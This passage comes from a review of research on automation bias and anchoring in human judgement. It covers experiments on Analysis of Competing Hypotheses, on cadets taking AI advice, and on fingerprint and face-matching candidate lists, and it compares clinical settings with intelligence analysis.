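Experiments with working analysts have tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method of comparing hypotheses by hand, rather than a machine's ranking. The analyst draws up a matrix of hypotheses and evidence, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The American and British governments recommend ACH in handbooks for analysts.

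Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, asked analysts to estimate the probabilities of several hypotheses. One group had just trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and used it for the task, while another group from the same cohort had no such training. The analysts who used ACH were no more accurate, and probably slightly less so, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another.

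In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the 50 analysts in that experiment reached their answers. They found mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias and some signs that it increased inconsistency and error. Both papers draw on one experiment, so they are not independent evidence against the method.

ACH may have done badly because it ignores how likely each hypothesis was at the start, which matters when some start out more likely than others, as in this experiment. In an invented example, an exercise starts at 90% and an invasion at 10%. By Bayes' rule, a new report that is twice as likely if an invasion is coming raises the probability of an invasion only to 18%. An analyst who counts the report as evidence against an exercise, and has no evidence against an invasion, could still rank the invasion first.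 Dhami and colleagues found that analysts using ACH were less likely to use information about starting rates.

In 2016, Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British Cabinet Office taught to analysts. Her participants assessed a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons that governments had used to justify the 2003 invasion. ACH did not significantly reduce the share of participants who showed confirmation bias or serial position effects.

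None of these experiments shows whether analysts anchor on a tool's first hypothesis, because none used a tool that suggested one. They do show that an agency should not count on ACH to protect analysts from bias. The agency also should not assume that analysts are badly biased to begin with, since some researchers, including Dhami and colleagues, think critics overstate how common cognitive bias is in intelligence work.

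### Military cadets with an AI adviser

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested machine advice in *What is Human in Judgment?*, though on future army officers rather than analysts. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, based on the shape of the wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

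The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used that survey to study the same task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

Like the loss rates for ILIAD and QMR, these percentages look low partly because of their denominator, which includes all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, their adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Even these rates include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If both groups did as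 well in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer for wrong advice about 10% of the time and the public about 35%.

The cadets' advantage may not reflect better judgement about AI. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time, so members of the public had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The researchers suggest that training, including training in AI, may explain the gap. However, background in AI did not predict these errors in their model, and the public took the survey three years before the cadets.

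Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that distrust of AI was the more common problem. This conclusion is doubtful. The cadets completed about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who had already given the right answer and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice.

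More encouragingly, cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Cadets therefore adjusted to what they were told about the adviser's reliability, although the advice was equally good in both cases. It is unknown whether they would do the same with a ranked list, since they received only one answer at a time.

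### Ranked lists of fingerprints and faces

The best evidence on the effect of list position comes from forensic science. Dror and Wertheim had experts assess the same case with the correct answer in different places on the list, which the medical trials did not do. They gave 23 fingerprint examiners 160 marks, each with a computer-generated list of 10 or 20 candidate prints. For each mark, the matching print was first on some examiners' lists and near the top, near the bottom or last on others, but most examiners' lists did not include it. The examiners believed this was ordinary casework, and they had to check every candidate.

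| Position of the matching print | Share of matches that examiners failed to identify |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth of 10 or 15th of 20 | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

The differences are not statistically significant. On average, examiners failed to identify the match 2.4 percentage points more often when it was not first. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points less often to 7 points more often, so a modest effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. Another experiment by the same researchers varied both the position of the match and the scores beside the prints. Position again had no significant overall effect on misses.

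Position may matter more when examiners hurry. In the main experiment, examiners made more errors at lower positions when they compared prints quickly. But the researchers did not control how long examiners took, and a difficult print could affect both the time and the error rate.

Dror and Wertheim put more emphasis on the 49 cases in which examiners identified the wrong print. Most of the wrong prints were in the first two positions, even on lists that had the true match lower down. The researchers take this as evidence of bias, but the computer had put the most similar prints at the top, and those are the easiest to mistake for a match wherever they appear. The researchers reply that similarity alone would cause errors only on lists without the true match, but an examiner can fail to recognise the true match and still mistake a lookalike for it. Up to 37 of the 49 errors may also have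 been slips, such as clicking a button twice.

A separate experiment in the same report shuffled some of the lists, which could have separated the effect of position from that of similarity. Wrong identifications again clustered near the top, but the published analysis of position combines the shuffled lists with the unshuffled ones.

A face-matching experiment also found that rank affected impressions more than decisions. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people online to compare a robber's photograph with three lookalikes. The researchers ordered the faces at random and gave the first a computer confidence score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. Participants rated the first face most similar to the robber (4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20), yet the 110 who identified someone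 as the robber chose the three faces almost equally often. Most participants did poorly on an attention check, so some may have ignored the scores. In a second task, they most often chose whichever face came with a record of similar crimes, which suggests that a background file could mislead an analyst more than a machine's score could.

Lists of candidate fingerprints or faces have something in common with both kinds of analyst work. At most one candidate is correct, as with rival hypotheses, but each must be checked separately, like a lead. The fingerprint examiners had to check every candidate, so their results can't show what happens when an analyst starts at the top of a queue and stops partway, which is when position would matter most.

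### Where the settings differ

| | Clinician with a list of diagnoses | Analyst with rival hypotheses | Analyst with a queue of leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the truth become known? | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes for leads she opens, rarely for the rest |
| How quickly? | Hours to months | Months to years, if ever | Days to years |
| How common is the target? | Most patients have some condition to find | Usually one explanation is true, though it may not be listed | Very few leads are real |
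| How long is the list? | Usually 5 to 50 entries | A handful | Hundreds or thousands |
| Who enters the data? | Usually the clinician | The analyst or an automated system | Mostly automated systems and other people |
| Might an adversary deceive the system? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

The table describes typical cases, and the effects that follow are inferences. No experiment discussed here has measured them in analysts with ranked lists.

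An analyst who seldom learns the truth cannot find out how often the tool's first suggestion is right, so she has to base her trust on the tool's reputation or on how convincing its suggestions sound. This should make her more likely to adopt a well-regarded tool's first suggestion, though it could also make her too suspicious of a good tool.

Slow feedback should also weaken any protection that comes with experience. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave Australian passport officers lists of eight faces that software had picked as similar to an applicant's. The 24 officers who routinely checked such lists had been in the job for an average of eight years, but they did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, with much more training and practice, did 20 percentage points better. The study shows that people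 can use a tool's lists for years without becoming good at it. The researchers did not test the effect of feedback, and they put the faces in random order, so the study does not measure anchoring.

When real leads are rare, even a good ranking produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 leads are real and the tool puts nine of them in the top 100. The other 91 are false alarms. An analyst who sees this every day would probably be less inclined than a clinician to believe the first entry, and more likely to dismiss a real lead. White and colleagues included the right face on half of their lists, far more often than officers would normally see it, so even their error rates may not apply to everyday searches.

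Rarity also makes it more harmful to accept a conclusion on too little evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people whose AI tool recommended an answer required less evidence than people without AI, although their overall accuracy was similar. Expertise did not prevent this, but people whose tool was designed around hypotheses instead of recommendations required about as much evidence as people without AI.

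An invented example shows how equal accuracy can hide such a change. A strict analyst catches 70% of real leads and clears 90% of innocent ones, while a lenient one catches 90% and clears 70%. If half the leads are real, both are right 80% of the time. If only 10 in 1,000 are real, the strict analyst catches seven and pursues 99 innocent leads, while the lenient one catches nine and pursues 297.

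List length should have opposite effects on the two tasks. An analyst can easily read three or four hypotheses, so she should overlook fewer entries than a clinician with 20 diagnoses. In a queue of thousands of leads, she has to leave most unopened. That is sensible if the ranking is good, but she won't notice a bad ranking, because nobody checks the leads at the bottom. Automation may also leave fewer people to do the checking. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify military targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

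When a tool ranks hypotheses using data from sensors and databases, the ranking is less likely to reflect the analyst's own first idea than it would be for a clinician, so the tool's agreement with her should be stronger evidence that she is right. But she may also know less about what went into the ranking, which would make a wrong first suggestion harder to challenge. An analyst who describes the evidence to a language model and asks it to rank her hypotheses is in much the same position as the clinician.

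Intelligence analysts face adversaries who want the tool to be wrong, and medicine has no close equivalent. The possibility of deception should make analysts more sceptical of a first suggestion than clinicians are. In Whitesmith's experiment, that possibility influenced participants' judgements of credibility more than any other factor. But analysts who are sceptical of a single source may not be sceptical of a ranking that combines hundreds of them. An error planted by an adversary may also be more dangerous than an accidental one. The researchers in the skin-lesion experiment planted errors at random, whereas an adversary would choose a false hypothesis that the analyst already found believable, or make a real plot look ordinary enough to stay near the bottom of the queue.
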